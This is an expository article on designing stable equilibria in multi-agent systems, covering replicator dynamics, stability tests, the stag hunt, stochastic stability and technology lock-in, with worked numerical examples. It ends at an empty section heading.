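# Designing Stable Equilibria in Systems of Many Agents Before They Lock In

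## Equilibrium, stability, feedback and lock-in

A stable equilibrium in a system of many agents is a pattern of joint behaviour in which each agent does best by carrying on, given what the others do, and small disturbances die away. For example, drivers in a country all keep to the same side of the road, and traders all accept the same currency, mostly without anyone forcing them. Many systems have several such patterns, some much better than others for the people who live with them, and small events near the beginning can decide which one the system reaches. Designing for stability means choosing rules, payoffs, information or starting conditions so that the system moves to a good pattern and stays there. The designer is whoever can make those choices, such as a regulator, a standards committee or someone writing a network protocol.

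Game theory describes what each agent gains from its own choice, given the choices of others. Dynamical systems theory describes how a system's state changes over time. Evolutionary game theory combines the two. It began in the early 1970s, when the British biologist John Maynard Smith set out to explain why animals so often display at a rival instead of fighting. Economists later used it to model people who learn and imitate. *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a survey by the economist Sandholm (2007), lists further uses in transport, computer science and sociology.

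### Games and their equilibria

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how well a player does, for example in money, time saved or offspring. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium is strict if any player who changes alone does worse.

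Neither definition requires the outcome to be good. In the prisoner's dilemma Sandholm uses, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Play may also fail to return to an equilibrium after a disturbance. Suppose drivers meet in pairs on a narrow road, each having chosen to keep left or keep right, and each earns 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. Everyone keeping left is a strict equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping right. An even split between left and right is a third equilibrium, because a driver then earns one half on average either way and nobody gains by switching. But if a few drivers switch to the left, keeping left becomes slightly better for everyone else, and play starts to move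 further from the even split. Nash's definition compares one player's payoffs while everyone else holds still, so it doesn't cover what happens once the others respond. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) raises two further questions that the definition doesn't answer: how players who know no game theory find an equilibrium, and which one they play when there are several.

### A rule of motion for two strategies

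To answer those questions, we need a dynamic, which is a rule for how players' behaviour changes over time, given what they earn or observe. The best-known example is the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Biologists introduced it as a model of natural selection. Sandholm derives the same equation from a model of imitation, in which each player occasionally observes another at random and, if the other earns more, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

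For two strategies, A and B, the derivation takes a few lines. Let x be the share of the population that plays A. When A earns more, the players who might switch are the B-players, a share 1 − x, and each of them happens to look at an A-player with probability x. The flow from B to A is therefore x(1 − x) times the payoff difference. When B earns more, the same product gives the flow in the opposite direction. In both cases:

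rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (payoff to A − payoff to B)

The factor x(1 − x) is never negative, so the sign of the payoff difference alone determines which way the population moves. The factor also makes change slow when either strategy is rare, because there are few examples to copy or few players left to convert.

In the driving game, let x be the share of drivers who keep left. Keeping left earns x and keeping right earns 1 − x, so the advantage of keeping left is 2x − 1. In Maynard Smith's contrasting hawk-dove game, two animals compete for a resource worth 2. A dove only displays, while a hawk escalates. Two doves get 1 each, and a hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning 2 or suffering an injury worth −4, which averages −1. If x is the share of hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3x on average and a dove earns 1 − x, so the hawk's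 advantage is 1 − 2x.

| | Keep left or keep right | Hawk-dove |
|---|---|---|
| x stands for | share keeping left | share of hawks |
| Payoff difference | 2x − 1 | 1 − 2x |
| Rate of change at x = 0.6 | +0.048 | −0.048 |
| Rate of change at x = 0.4 | −0.048 | +0.048 |
| States that attract | x = 0 and x = 1 | x = ½ |
| State or states that repel | x = ½ | x = 0 and x = 1 |

The two equations differ only in sign. The driving game has positive feedback. Each extra left-keeper makes keeping left more rewarding, so a change leads to more change in the same direction. The even split is a tipping threshold, the share of adopters above which the population goes to one end and below which it goes to the other. Hawk-dove has negative feedback. Each extra hawk lowers the other hawks' payoff more than the doves', so an excess of hawks makes being a dove more attractive and the population moves back.

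Positive feedback makes the even split unstable but the two ends stable, since a driver who keeps right where nearly everyone keeps left fares badly in almost every meeting. Sandholm describes both positive feedback and its opposite in general form. In games with strategic complementarities, higher choices by others make one's own higher choices relatively more attractive. Under self-defeating externalities, when players switch strategies, the payoffs of the strategies they abandon rise by at least as much as those of the strategies they adopt. If they always rise by strictly more, the game has a single equilibrium, and the replicator dynamic reaches it from any start at which every strategy is present.

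### What stability means

A rest point is a state at which the rate of change is zero. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) call a rest point stable if paths that start close enough to it stay close, and attracting if paths that start near it end up at it. A rest point with both properties is asymptotically stable, or an attractor. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up there. An attractor can also be a set of states, such as a closed cycle.

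Both properties matter, because a system can stray a long way from a point before returning to it. *Internal (Lyapunov) Stability*, a chapter of MIT lecture notes by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, describes a system in which nearly every path ends at one point on a circle, but a path that starts just beyond that point travels the whole way round before reaching it. In a power grid or a financial market, all the damage might happen during that excursion.

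Hofbauer and Sigmund report that under the replicator dynamic, every strict equilibrium is an attractor and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. Neither converse holds. The even split on the road is a Nash equilibrium but is unstable, and the half-hawk population is an attractor but not a strict equilibrium, since hawks and doves earn the same there. A designer who finds a strict equilibrium therefore already has local stability, while other states need further tests.

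### Tests for a rest point

With two strategies, the simplest test of stability is the slope of the rate of change at the rest point. A small deviation changes at a rate of roughly the slope times its own size, so it shrinks exponentially if the slope is negative and grows exponentially if the slope is positive. In the driving game the slopes at x = 0, ½ and 1 are −1, +½ and −1, and in hawk-dove they are +1, −½ and +1. A slope of −½ means that a small deviation halves about every 1.4 units of time. If the slope is zero, the test can't determine stability. For example, a deviation d shrinks if it changes at the rate −d³ and grows if it changes at the rate +d³, although the slope at d = 0 is zero in both cases.

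With more strategies, the shares can deviate in more directions, so the slope is replaced by a matrix called the Jacobian, which gives the response of each share's rate of change to small changes in the shares. Its real eigenvalues are the growth rates of deviations along particular directions, while complex eigenvalues describe deviations that spiral. The rest point is an attractor if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts and unstable if any has a positive real part.

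One of Sandholm's examples shows why all the eigenvalues matter. Players choose 1, 2 or 3, and two players earn the number they chose if they match and nothing otherwise. The game has seven symmetric Nash equilibria: three in which everyone makes the same choice, three two-way mixes and one three-way mix. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the eigenvalue for an unused strategy is the payoff it would earn minus the population's average payoff. When everyone plays 1, the average is 1 and a newcomer playing 2 or 3 would earn 0, so both eigenvalues are −1 and the population returns to this state after a small change. When two thirds of players choose 1 and one third choose 2, the average is ⅔. Newcomers playing 3 would earn nothing and die out, with an eigenvalue of −⅔, but a shift between 1 and 2 would grow, with an eigenvalue of +⅔, so the mix is unstable. At the three-way mix, every deviation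 grows. Only the three uniform populations are stable, and players earn three times as much in the best of them as in the worst.

Eigenvalues with a real part of exactly zero don't establish whether an equilibrium is stable, just as a zero slope doesn't. The standard example is a frictionless pendulum hanging straight down. LibreTexts' *Lypanunov's Indirect Method* notes that the Jacobian test is inconclusive for this case, though other methods can determine its stability.

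Maynard Smith's test for stability uses only the game's payoffs, so it needs no equation for how the population changes over time. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of newcomers playing any other strategy cannot invade a population that uses it. This requires two conditions. First, no other strategy may do better against the stable strategy than it does against itself, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Second, if another strategy does equally well against the stable strategy, the stable strategy must do better against that other strategy than the other strategy does against itself.

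In hawk-dove, suppose residents each play hawk half the time and newcomers play hawk with probability q. Both types earn ½ against residents, so the outcome depends on the second condition, which compares their payoffs against newcomers. Residents earn 1.5 − 2q against newcomers, and newcomers earn 1 − 2q² against each other, so the residents' advantage is 2(q − ½)², which is positive for every q other than ½. In the driving game, the advantage of residents who choose sides evenly at random is −2(q − ½)², so any newcomers who favour one side can invade. A population that always keeps right can resist invasion, but only by small groups. Hofbauer and Sigmund call the size at which an invasion succeeds the invasion barrier, and for newcomers who always keep left it is one half of the population.

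An evolutionarily stable strategy is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. If it gives every available strategy some weight, the population converges to it from any starting point where all of them are present. Sandholm shows that such a mix is also locally stable under a wide range of other dynamics, which helps a designer who does not know exactly how the agents learn. But some games have no evolutionarily stable strategy, such as rock-paper-scissors when a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, and some attractors are not evolutionarily stable strategies. The concept also makes much less sense when players belong to separate populations, because newcomers then never play against each other.

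The most powerful test uses a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a quantity that is lowest at the rest point and never rises along any nearby path, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If such a function exists, the rest point is stable. If the function also falls everywhere near the rest point except at the point itself, the rest point is an attractor. The test doesn't require solving the equation of motion. Some works, including Hofbauer and Sigmund's, reverse the sign and use a quantity that rises.

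For hawk-dove, a suitable function is −½ ln(4x(1 − x)), which is zero at x = ½ and grows without limit as x approaches 0 or 1. Along the replicator dynamic it falls at the rate ½(1 − 2x)², which is positive except at x = ½. Any population that contains both hawks and doves therefore converges to half of each. Neither the slope nor the Jacobian could have established this global result. In the driving game the same function rises at the same rate, so any unevenly mixed population moves further from x = ½.

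A Lyapunov function can also bound a basin. For the all-left state, one such function is the share that keeps right, 1 − x. It falls whenever x lies between ½ and 1, so if fewer than half keep right at the start, that share must shrink until everyone keeps left. Likewise, in larger systems, if the function falls everywhere inside one of its own level curves, no path can cross outward, and the whole enclosed region belongs to the basin.

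In *Internal Stability for LTI Systems*, another chapter of the MIT notes, Dahleh and colleagues write that constructing the function for an arbitrary nonlinear system is not trivial, and a failed search proves nothing. According to *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017), such direct methods also tend to be inefficient in systems with many variables and to give conservative bounds, so the true basin may be much larger than the proven one.

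### How large a disturbance a state can take

An attractor can pass the slope test even if its basin is tiny. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) therefore recommends looking at the size of the basin and the distance from the current state to its edge. A population with 95 per cent of its drivers on the left and one with 55 per cent are both heading for the all-left state. If one driver in ten switches to the right, the first population recovers but the second ends up on the right. A shift to the left would push neither population out of the basin, so the direction of a disturbance matters as well as its size.

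When no Lyapunov function is known, simulation can estimate the size of the basin. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw many starting points at random, run the system forward from each, and measure the fraction that end at the attractor. The starting points have to cover the whole space well and evenly. *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (2016) weights states by how likely a large disturbance is to push the system into them, and this weighting can change the result greatly. For drivers choosing a side of the road, half of all starting points lead to everyone driving on the left, but if no disturbance ever moves more than a fifth of the drivers, the all-left state always recovers.

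Simulation can only estimate stability, whereas a Lyapunov function can prove it. Even after a thousand runs without failure, a bad basin could still cover 0.3 per cent of the space, at 95 per cent confidence. Some basins also have edges so finely interleaved that a tiny error in the starting point changes the outcome. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) examines how the method performs on such basins.

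### Lock-in

A system is locked in when it cannot leave a state, or when leaving would take longer than anyone can wait or pay for. These two cases have different causes and need different remedies.

A population that changes only by imitation can never bring back a strategy that has died out, because nobody is left to copy. For example, a hawk-dove population made up entirely of doves stays that way forever under the replicator dynamic. This state is not a Nash equilibrium, since a hawk would earn 2 where each dove earns 1, and the arrival of a few hawks is enough to end the lock-in.

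When all drivers keep right, they know they could keep left, and a few may do so, but each one who does is worse off. The convention changes only if more than half the drivers switch within a short time. Occasional mistakes could eventually bring this about, but the wait may be longer than anyone's lifetime. Outside shocks can also eventually push a system out of its equilibrium. If the system returns after 99 out of 100 large disturbances, and has time to settle between them, the chance that it is still in the same basin falls to one half after 69 disturbances. Whether that amounts to lock-in depends on whether the disturbances arrive daily or once a century. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) also takes the timescale of recovery into account, and counts a return only if it happens within an acceptable time.

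The replicator equation also shows how a drift becomes harder to reverse. If 49 per cent of drivers start on the left, just below the threshold, a designer who wants everyone on the left has to persuade a little over 1 per cent of all drivers to switch. After 3.2 units of time, the share on the left has fallen to 45 per cent, and the designer has to persuade more than 5 per cent. This rises to more than 25 per cent after 6.7 units and more than 45 per cent after 9.3. The drift is slowest at the beginning, when the fewest drivers need to switch, so a designer who waits for a clear trend may have to persuade many more.

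### What a designer can change

Hofbauer and Sigmund observe that feedback in a population depends on the population's structure, the game, and how strategies spread. A designer can therefore work on payoffs, information, the starting point, who meets whom, and the speed of response.

The most familiar method is to change the payoffs. A subsidy s for keeping left turns the payoff difference into 2x − 1 + s and moves the threshold from ½ to (1 − s)/2. With s = 0.2 the threshold drops to 40 per cent, so a population at 45 per cent begins to move left, and the designer can end the subsidy once the share passes one half. If s is greater than 1, the threshold vanishes and keeping left is always better. In hawk-dove, the stable share of hawks equals the prize divided by the injury cost, so raising the cost from 4 to 8 lowers the share from one half to one quarter. This reduction lasts only as long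 as the higher cost does, because the feedback is negative. A temporary change in payoffs can have a permanent effect only when feedback is positive, as it is when people choose which side to keep to.

Information determines which strategies players consider. Imitators see only what others already do. But if players can work out what an untried strategy would earn, the all-dove population will no longer stay all-dove, because someone will notice that a hawk would earn twice as much.

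When a system has several basins of attraction, the starting point determines which equilibrium it reaches. If a road opens with 60 per cent of drivers on the left, the rest will move to the left without any payment. In hawk-dove, the starting point affects only how long the population takes to reach its stable mix, provided both types are present.

The designer may also be able to choose who meets whom. Suppose the animals in hawk-dove are divided into owners and intruders, and each contest is between an owner and an intruder. The payoffs are unchanged, but a state with half hawks in each group is no longer stable. If owners become slightly more aggressive, intruders do better by giving way, which rewards the owners' aggression, until one group consists of hawks and the other of doves. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) states the general rule that, for separate populations under the replicator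 dynamic, a state is an attractor if and only if it is a strict equilibrium.

Even with negative feedback, an equilibrium can be unstable if the population responds too quickly. The equations so far assume that the population adjusts continuously. If it adjusts in rounds, Dahleh and colleagues show that stability requires each eigenvalue of the round-by-round rule to have a magnitude below 1. Suppose that in each round the hawk share moves by h times its rate of change. Near the middle, a deviation is then multiplied by 1 − h/2 every round. With h = 1, the deviation halves each round. With h = 3, the population overshoots to the other side by half the previous deviation, but still settles. With h above 4, each overshoot is larger than the last, so the population moves away from an equilibrium it would have approached if it had adjusted more slowly. Limiting how many players may revise their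 choice in one round restores stability without changing any payoffs.

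## A population that must choose between a safe and a better equilibrium

Unlike the driving game, where keeping left and keeping right are equally good conventions, the stag hunt has one convention that is better for everyone but that nobody wants to follow alone. Two hunters each decide, without consulting the other, whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, they catch it and each earns 4, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone earns 0. A hunter who chooses hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Firms face a similar choice when a joint project is profitable only if they all invest. Bank customers do too when each would rather leave their money in the bank as long as the others do.

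### Two stable states with unequal basins

Suppose hunters from a large population meet at random in pairs, and let x be the share who hunt stag. A stag hunter earns 4x on average and a hare hunter earns 3, so the advantage of stag is 4x − 3. Under the replicator dynamic:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(4x − 3)

The population moves to all-stag if x starts above the tipping threshold of ¾, and to all-hare if it starts below. The slopes at x = 0, ¾ and 1 are −3, +¾ and −1, so both uniform populations are attractors and the mixed one is unstable.

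All-stag gives everyone 4 instead of 3, which makes it the payoff-dominant equilibrium. But all-hare has a basin three times as large, which makes it risk dominant. A simple test for risk dominance is to assume that the partner is equally likely to choose either option, in which case a hunter expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Comparing the losses from deviating alone gives the same answer, since a lone deviator loses 3 at all-hare but only 1 at all-stag. Small deviations from all-hare also shrink three times as quickly as small deviations from all-stag.

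### A subsidy that can end

Suppose a designer pays s to everyone who hunts stag, whatever the partner does. The advantage of stag becomes 4x + s − 3, and the threshold falls to (3 − s)/4. If s is greater than 1, the threshold is below one half, so stag is risk dominant. If s is greater than 3, even a lone stag hunter earns more than a hare hunter, so all-hare is no longer an equilibrium.

A subsidy that makes stag risk dominant may still be too small to move a population to it. With s = 2 the threshold is 25 per cent, so a population in which 5 per cent hunt stag still goes back to all-hare. For stag hunting to spread, the subsidy has to exceed 3 − 4x, where x is the share hunting stag, so the required subsidy grows if the designer waits while that share falls. When 70 per cent hunt stag, anything above 0.2 is enough. Without a subsidy, that share falls to 50 per cent after 1.7 units of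 time, when the subsidy would have to exceed 1, and to 5 per cent after 3.2, when it would have to exceed 2.8.

As in the driving game, the subsidy can end once the population passes its ordinary threshold, which here is three quarters hunting stag. The table shows the cost of reaching that threshold under the replicator dynamic if 5 per cent hunt stag at the start.

| Subsidy | Threshold while it lasts | Time until 75 per cent hunt stag | Total spending per member of the population |
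|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 2.5 per cent | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | none | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | none | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The largest subsidy costs the least overall because the population crosses the threshold much sooner. This result depends on the replicator dynamic, in which people switch faster when the payoff difference is larger. If hunters reconsider only once a season, however much they stand to gain, a larger subsidy may cost more. In either case, each hunter gains an extra 1 per unit of time once everyone hunts stag, so the benefits soon exceed the spending. But a designer who stops the subsidy at 70 per cent loses everything spent, since the population slides back to the safe equilibrium.

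A designer could also pay agents only when their partners fail to cooperate, which would cost nothing once everyone hunts stag. Another option is to recruit a committed minority who hunt stag regardless of payoff.

### Counting mistakes

The replicator dynamic leaves out chance, but people make mistakes, experiment, and leave, and the newcomers who replace them don't know the local habits. In 1990, Foster and Young's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* introduced a concept of stability for systems in which such disturbances never stop. A state is stochastically stable if the system still spends a substantial part of its time there in the long run as mistakes become extremely rare. They showed that this differs from being an attractor and from evolutionary stability. All-stag and all-hare meet both older criteria, but only one of them is stochastically stable.

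To see which one, suppose 20 hunters each play all the other 19 in every round. Each chooses the best reply to the others' choices in the previous round but, with a small probability ε, does the opposite by mistake. Stag is the best reply if at least 15 of the other 19 hunted stag, because 4 × 15/19 is a little more than 3 and 4 × 14/19 is a little less.

If agents never make mistakes, the population soon reaches all-stag or all-hare and stays there. Mistakes allow it to leave either state, but one is harder to leave than the other.

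Five simultaneous mistakes are enough to move the population from all-stag to all-hare. Each of the 15 remaining stag hunters sees only 14 others hunting stag and switches to hare. The five who erred see 15 stag hunters and return to stag, but they are too few to sustain it, so everyone hunts hare a round later. Leaving all-hare takes 16 simultaneous mistakes, because with 15, each mistaken stag hunter would see only 14 others and return to hare.

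A particular set of k hunters all err in the same round with probability εᵏ. The chance of leaving all-stag is therefore roughly proportional to ε⁵, and the chance of leaving all-hare to ε¹⁶. As ε shrinks, leaving all-hare becomes negligibly likely compared with leaving all-stag, so the population spends almost all its time at all-hare. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) used this kind of argument to show that ongoing mistakes drastically reduce the set of equilibria a population can settle on in the long run. With two strategies and a large enough population, only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) describes a related model that Peyton Young also published in 1993. Young's players respond to a small sample of recent rounds, but they too end up at the risk-dominant convention.

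A subsidy can therefore change the long-run outcome without eliminating either equilibrium. With s = 2, the two numbers are reversed, so leaving all-hare takes five mistakes and leaving all-stag takes 16.

### How long the long run is

Suppose each hunter makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time. There are 15,504 ways to choose five hunters out of 20, so the chance of exactly five mistakes in a round is 15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵, or about 1.3 in a million. Adding the cases with six or more raises this to 1.4 in a million. The table gives the same calculation for the other jumps.

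| Jump | Mistakes needed | Chance in any round | Average wait in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hunters leave all-stag | 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 730,000 |
| 20 hunters leave all-hare | 16 | 4.7 × 10⁻²⁹ | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 100 hunters leave all-stag | 25 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 8.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 hunters leave all-hare | 76 | 6 × 10⁻¹³⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹²⁹ |

If 20 hunters hunt once a day, all-stag lasts about 2,000 years on average. If they hunt once a second, it lasts eight and a half days. With 100 hunters and one round a second, even the easier jump, from all-stag to all-hare, would take about two billion times the age of the universe. All-hare is still the stochastically stable state, but that doesn't help predict what the 100 hunters will do.

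*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) concludes that when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines what people do. Independent mistakes are unlikely to move such a population away from all-stag, but a designer also cannot rely on them to move it out of all-hare. Even with a subsidy of 2, a group of 20 hunters at all-hare would wait 730,000 rounds on average for enough mistakes to start the move to stag. With a subsidy of 2.8, one mistake is enough, and at least one hunter errs in 18 per cent of rounds.

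These waiting times assume that people make mistakes independently. If a rumour persuades a quarter of the hunters to give up on the stag in the same week, all-stag collapses at once, whether there are 20 hunters or 20,000. A designer should therefore worry more about anything that could change many people's behaviour together than about individual mistakes.

### Hunters who meet only their neighbours

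The wait can be much shorter if people interact with only a few others. Suppose the 20 hunters stand in a circle, each plays only the two next to them, and one randomly chosen hunter reconsiders at a time. If one neighbour hunts stag and the other hunts hare, a hunter earns 2 on average from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Hare is therefore the best reply unless both neighbours hunt stag.

If one hunter at all-stag switches to hare by mistake, that hunter would like to switch back, but both neighbours would now rather hunt hare. Each of the three is equally likely to reconsider first, so the chance that a neighbour does is two thirds. Once two adjacent hunters hunt hare, each has a reason to continue, and the hunters on either side of them switch to hare one by one. With a 1 per cent error rate and 20 reconsiderations per round, all-stag collapses in fewer than 20 rounds on average.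 If everyone played everyone else on the same schedule, it would last about 200,000 rounds.

Weidenholzer describes a general version of this model in which each person has k neighbours on either side. A cluster of k adjacent people who adopt the risk-dominant strategy can take over the whole circle, however large it is. Under global interaction, the number of mistakes needed to switch equilibrium grows in proportion to the population.

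In the unsubsidised stag hunt, this speed works against the designer because hare spreads. But if the subsidy exceeds 1, a hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour prefers stag, and two adjacent recruits are enough to convert the circle. With a subsidy of 1.5, a designer would need nine recruits to be sure of converting 20 hunters who all play one another. Once the payments end, a single mistake can again make the circle collapse, while the 20 who all play one another would stay at all-stag for a very long time. A designer might therefore begin with tight clusters and a subsidy, then bring people into wider contact before withdrawing the money.

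Laboratory experiments support part of this account. In *Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998), people repeatedly played a three-player game with a payoff-dominant and a risk-dominant equilibrium. People in fixed groups quickly coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who played their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. A related experiment, *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, also found less coordination on the better equilibrium around a circle than in closed groups. The number of neighbours on the circle made no difference in the long run. The problem therefore seems to be overlap between groups rather than their small size, since a failure in a closed group cannot spread to the next one.

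People may also be able to choose whom they meet. In several models that Weidenholzer reviews, players can move between locations as well as change strategy. Someone surrounded by hare hunters can then move to a place where people hunt stag instead of switching to hare. As a result, the places with the worse convention empty out. If some people cannot move, both conventions may survive.

### What the result assumes about mistakes

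The count of five against 16 determines the long-run outcome only if hunters at all-stag make mistakes about as often as hunters at all-hare. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that there is no good reason to assume this. If mistakes are experiments, people who already earn the highest payoff in the game have much less reason to make them than people stuck in the worse equilibrium. If mistakes are errors of calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations.

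Bergin and Lipman prove that the result depends entirely on the assumption that the error rate is the same in every state. If the error rate can vary by state, then for any pattern of long-run behaviour that is possible without mistakes, such as all-stag, all-hare, or any division of time between them, some arbitrarily small error rates produce long-run behaviour as close to that pattern as one likes. Without mistakes, a population can stay at any strict equilibrium, so suitable error rates can select any of them.

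Suppose the 20 hunters err at rate ε near all-hare and at rate ε^α near all-stag. The probability of leaving all-stag is then of order ε^(5α), and the probability of leaving all-hare is of order ε^16, so all-stag is stochastically stable if α is greater than 3.2. This condition is demanding, since hunters who err 1 per cent of the time near all-hare would have to err less than about once in three million choices near all-stag.

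Bergin and Lipman point out a limit to their result. If the error rates in different states are fixed multiples of one another, the original prediction still holds. For example, if hunters err half as often at all-stag, the chance that they leave it in a given round falls by a factor of 30. Leaving all-stag is about 10²² times as likely as leaving all-hare, so this reduction hardly matters.

Another reply, which Weidenholzer attributes to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, relies on local interaction. When each hunter on the circle has two neighbours, one mistake can start the collapse of all-stag in a population of any size, but leaving all-hare takes at least one mistake for every two hunters. To reverse the prediction, α would have to be at least 10 for 20 hunters and at least 100 for 200. Any fixed difference in the order of the error rates is therefore too small to reverse the prediction once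 the circle is large enough.

Neither reply explains why people err, which Bergin and Lipman wanted economists to model. Until someone measures a population's error rates, stochastic stability is weak evidence about where that population will end up. A designer can still use the same calculation to see the value of preventing mistakes. Cutting the error rate of 20 hunters at all-stag from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises their average wait before a collapse from 730,000 rounds to about 65 billion.

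The outcome also depends on the rule people follow when they are not making mistakes. Weidenholzer reports that imitation can lead a population to the payoff-dominant equilibrium when best replies would lead it to the risk-dominant one. Suppose the 20 hunters form ten random pairs each round and then all copy whoever earned the most. If everyone has been hunting hare, two hunters who choose stag by mistake and happen to meet earn 4 while everyone else earns 3, so everyone hunts stag in the next round. With a 1 per cent error rate, this happens about once in 1,000 rounds. The population leaves all-stag only if at least one hunter in every pair errs, since otherwise someone still earns 4 from hunting stag. The chance of an error in every pair is about 1 in 10¹⁷ each round. So if people tend to copy the most successful, publishing what successful pairs earn may do more than a small subsidy to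 move them to the better equilibrium.

### Groups in the laboratory

Many experiments on this problem use the minimum-effort game, a stag hunt with more players and more choices. Each player chooses an effort level, and their payoff depends on that choice and on the lowest effort in the group. Suppose effort runs from 1 to 7, and each player earns twice the lowest effort minus their own. Players earn 7 each if they all choose 7, but only 1 each if they all choose 1. Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same level is a strict equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone earns less. Extra effort reduces that player's payoff without raising the minimum, while working less lowers the minimum and loses the player more than the effort saved.

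Group size matters a great deal in this game. Consider a player who thinks each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 earns 7 if all the others do the same and −5 if even one does not, while choosing 1 always earns 1. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else does too is more than one half. In a pair, the player needs to be just over 50 per cent confident that the other person will choose 7, but in a group of 16 whose members choose independently, the player needs to be more than 95 per cent confident in each of the others.

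*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. As Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) describe it, large groups repeatedly played a game with seven equilibria, which all the players would rank in the same order. Payoffs depended on the group's minimum effort, and effort in the large groups collapsed to the lowest level, even though everyone would have earned more at any higher one. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil later made payoffs depend on the group's median effort instead, so one careless or cautious person could no longer pull everyone down. The median from the first round then persisted in all the later rounds.

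Roberto Weber's 2006 experiment tested whether large groups could coordinate if they started small and grew slowly. He began with small groups, because they coordinate more easily, and told newcomers the group's history. Some of these groups kept up high effort at sizes where groups that start large usually fail. Slow growth may help because members have to trust fewer newcomers at once. If 15 people have reliably chosen 7 and one person joins, each of the 15 needs to be just over 50 per cent confident in the newcomer to keep choosing 7. If four people join at once, each needs to be more than 84 per cent confident in every newcomer.

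People can also use a price to predict what others will do. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993), in *Asset Markets as an Equilibrium Selection Mechanism*, had people trade the right to take part in a coordination game, and found that the market price conveyed information about which equilibrium to choose. In the stag hunt, someone who pays 3.5 for a place loses money by hunting hare, so the other hunters can infer that anyone who paid that price probably means to hunt stag.

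Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006) let groups settle into low effort, then raised the financial benefit of coordinating at a higher level. Effort rose, and once a group had reached a higher level, later cuts in the benefit had little effect. A temporary subsidy should work this way when feedback is positive. But large increases worked no better than small ones, which is harder to explain if the payment only moves the threshold. Group members may also have taken the increase as a signal to try again at the same time.

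Such a signal would matter especially for a bonus that rewards only joint success. If a designer adds b to the 4 that two stag hunters earn together, the threshold becomes 3/(4 + b), which is one half when b = 2 and still one quarter when b = 8. No bonus of this kind removes the all-hare equilibrium, because a lone stag hunter still earns nothing. Hunters must therefore still expect others to respond. Paying every stag hunter more than 3 works without that expectation, but the designer must then pay even those who catch nothing.

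## Competing technologies and the short time in which a choice is still open

A hunter who regrets choosing hare can try stag the next day, but someone who buys a machine usually keeps it for years, and each purchase affects what later buyers will want. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled a market of such purchases in which chance decides between two technologies early on and the result soon becomes very hard to undo. The version he published in 1989 became a standard reference on path dependence, which loosely means that where a system ends up depends on how it got there.

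The model assumes increasing returns, where a technology becomes more rewarding to adopt as more people adopt it. Users discover faults, manufacturers fix them, and mechanics learn to repair the technology. Standards such as which side of the road to drive on or which railway gauge to build also gain value simply because others use them.

### A lead that decides the market

Technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each buys once. Half are of type R, who prefer A when the two technologies have equally many users, and half are of type S, who prefer B. The types arrive in random order. The payoffs might be:

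| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 20 + number of past A-buyers | 10.5 + number of past B-buyers |
| Type S | 10.5 + number of past A-buyers | 20 + number of past B-buyers |

Let d be the number of past A-buyers minus the number of past B-buyers. An S-buyer gains d − 9.5 by choosing A over B, so S-buyers choose B until A leads by 10, then switch to A. Similarly, R-buyers switch to B once B leads by 10. Once either technology leads by 10, every later buyer chooses it, and each purchase increases the next buyer's gain from doing the same.

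The same 20 buyers can produce opposite results if they arrive in a different order. If ten R-buyers come first and ten S-buyers follow, all choose A, but if the S-buyers come first, all choose B. If the types alternate, each technology has ten users and the market is still open.

Arthur contrasts this with technologies that become less rewarding as more people adopt them. Hydroelectric power is an example, because builders use the best dam sites first. When one technology gets far enough ahead, both types of adopter choose the other, which limits the lead. Each technology's share therefore approaches one half, and early chance events have no lasting effect.

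Both technologies can survive increasing returns if those returns have a limit. In the example, if past buyers could never add more than 9 to a technology's payoff, nobody would give up a natural preference worth 9.5. Arthur also assumes that buyers cannot wait, that they don't care what later buyers will choose, and that nobody owns either technology. An owner might cut the price early to build a lead.

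### What the same push buys early and late

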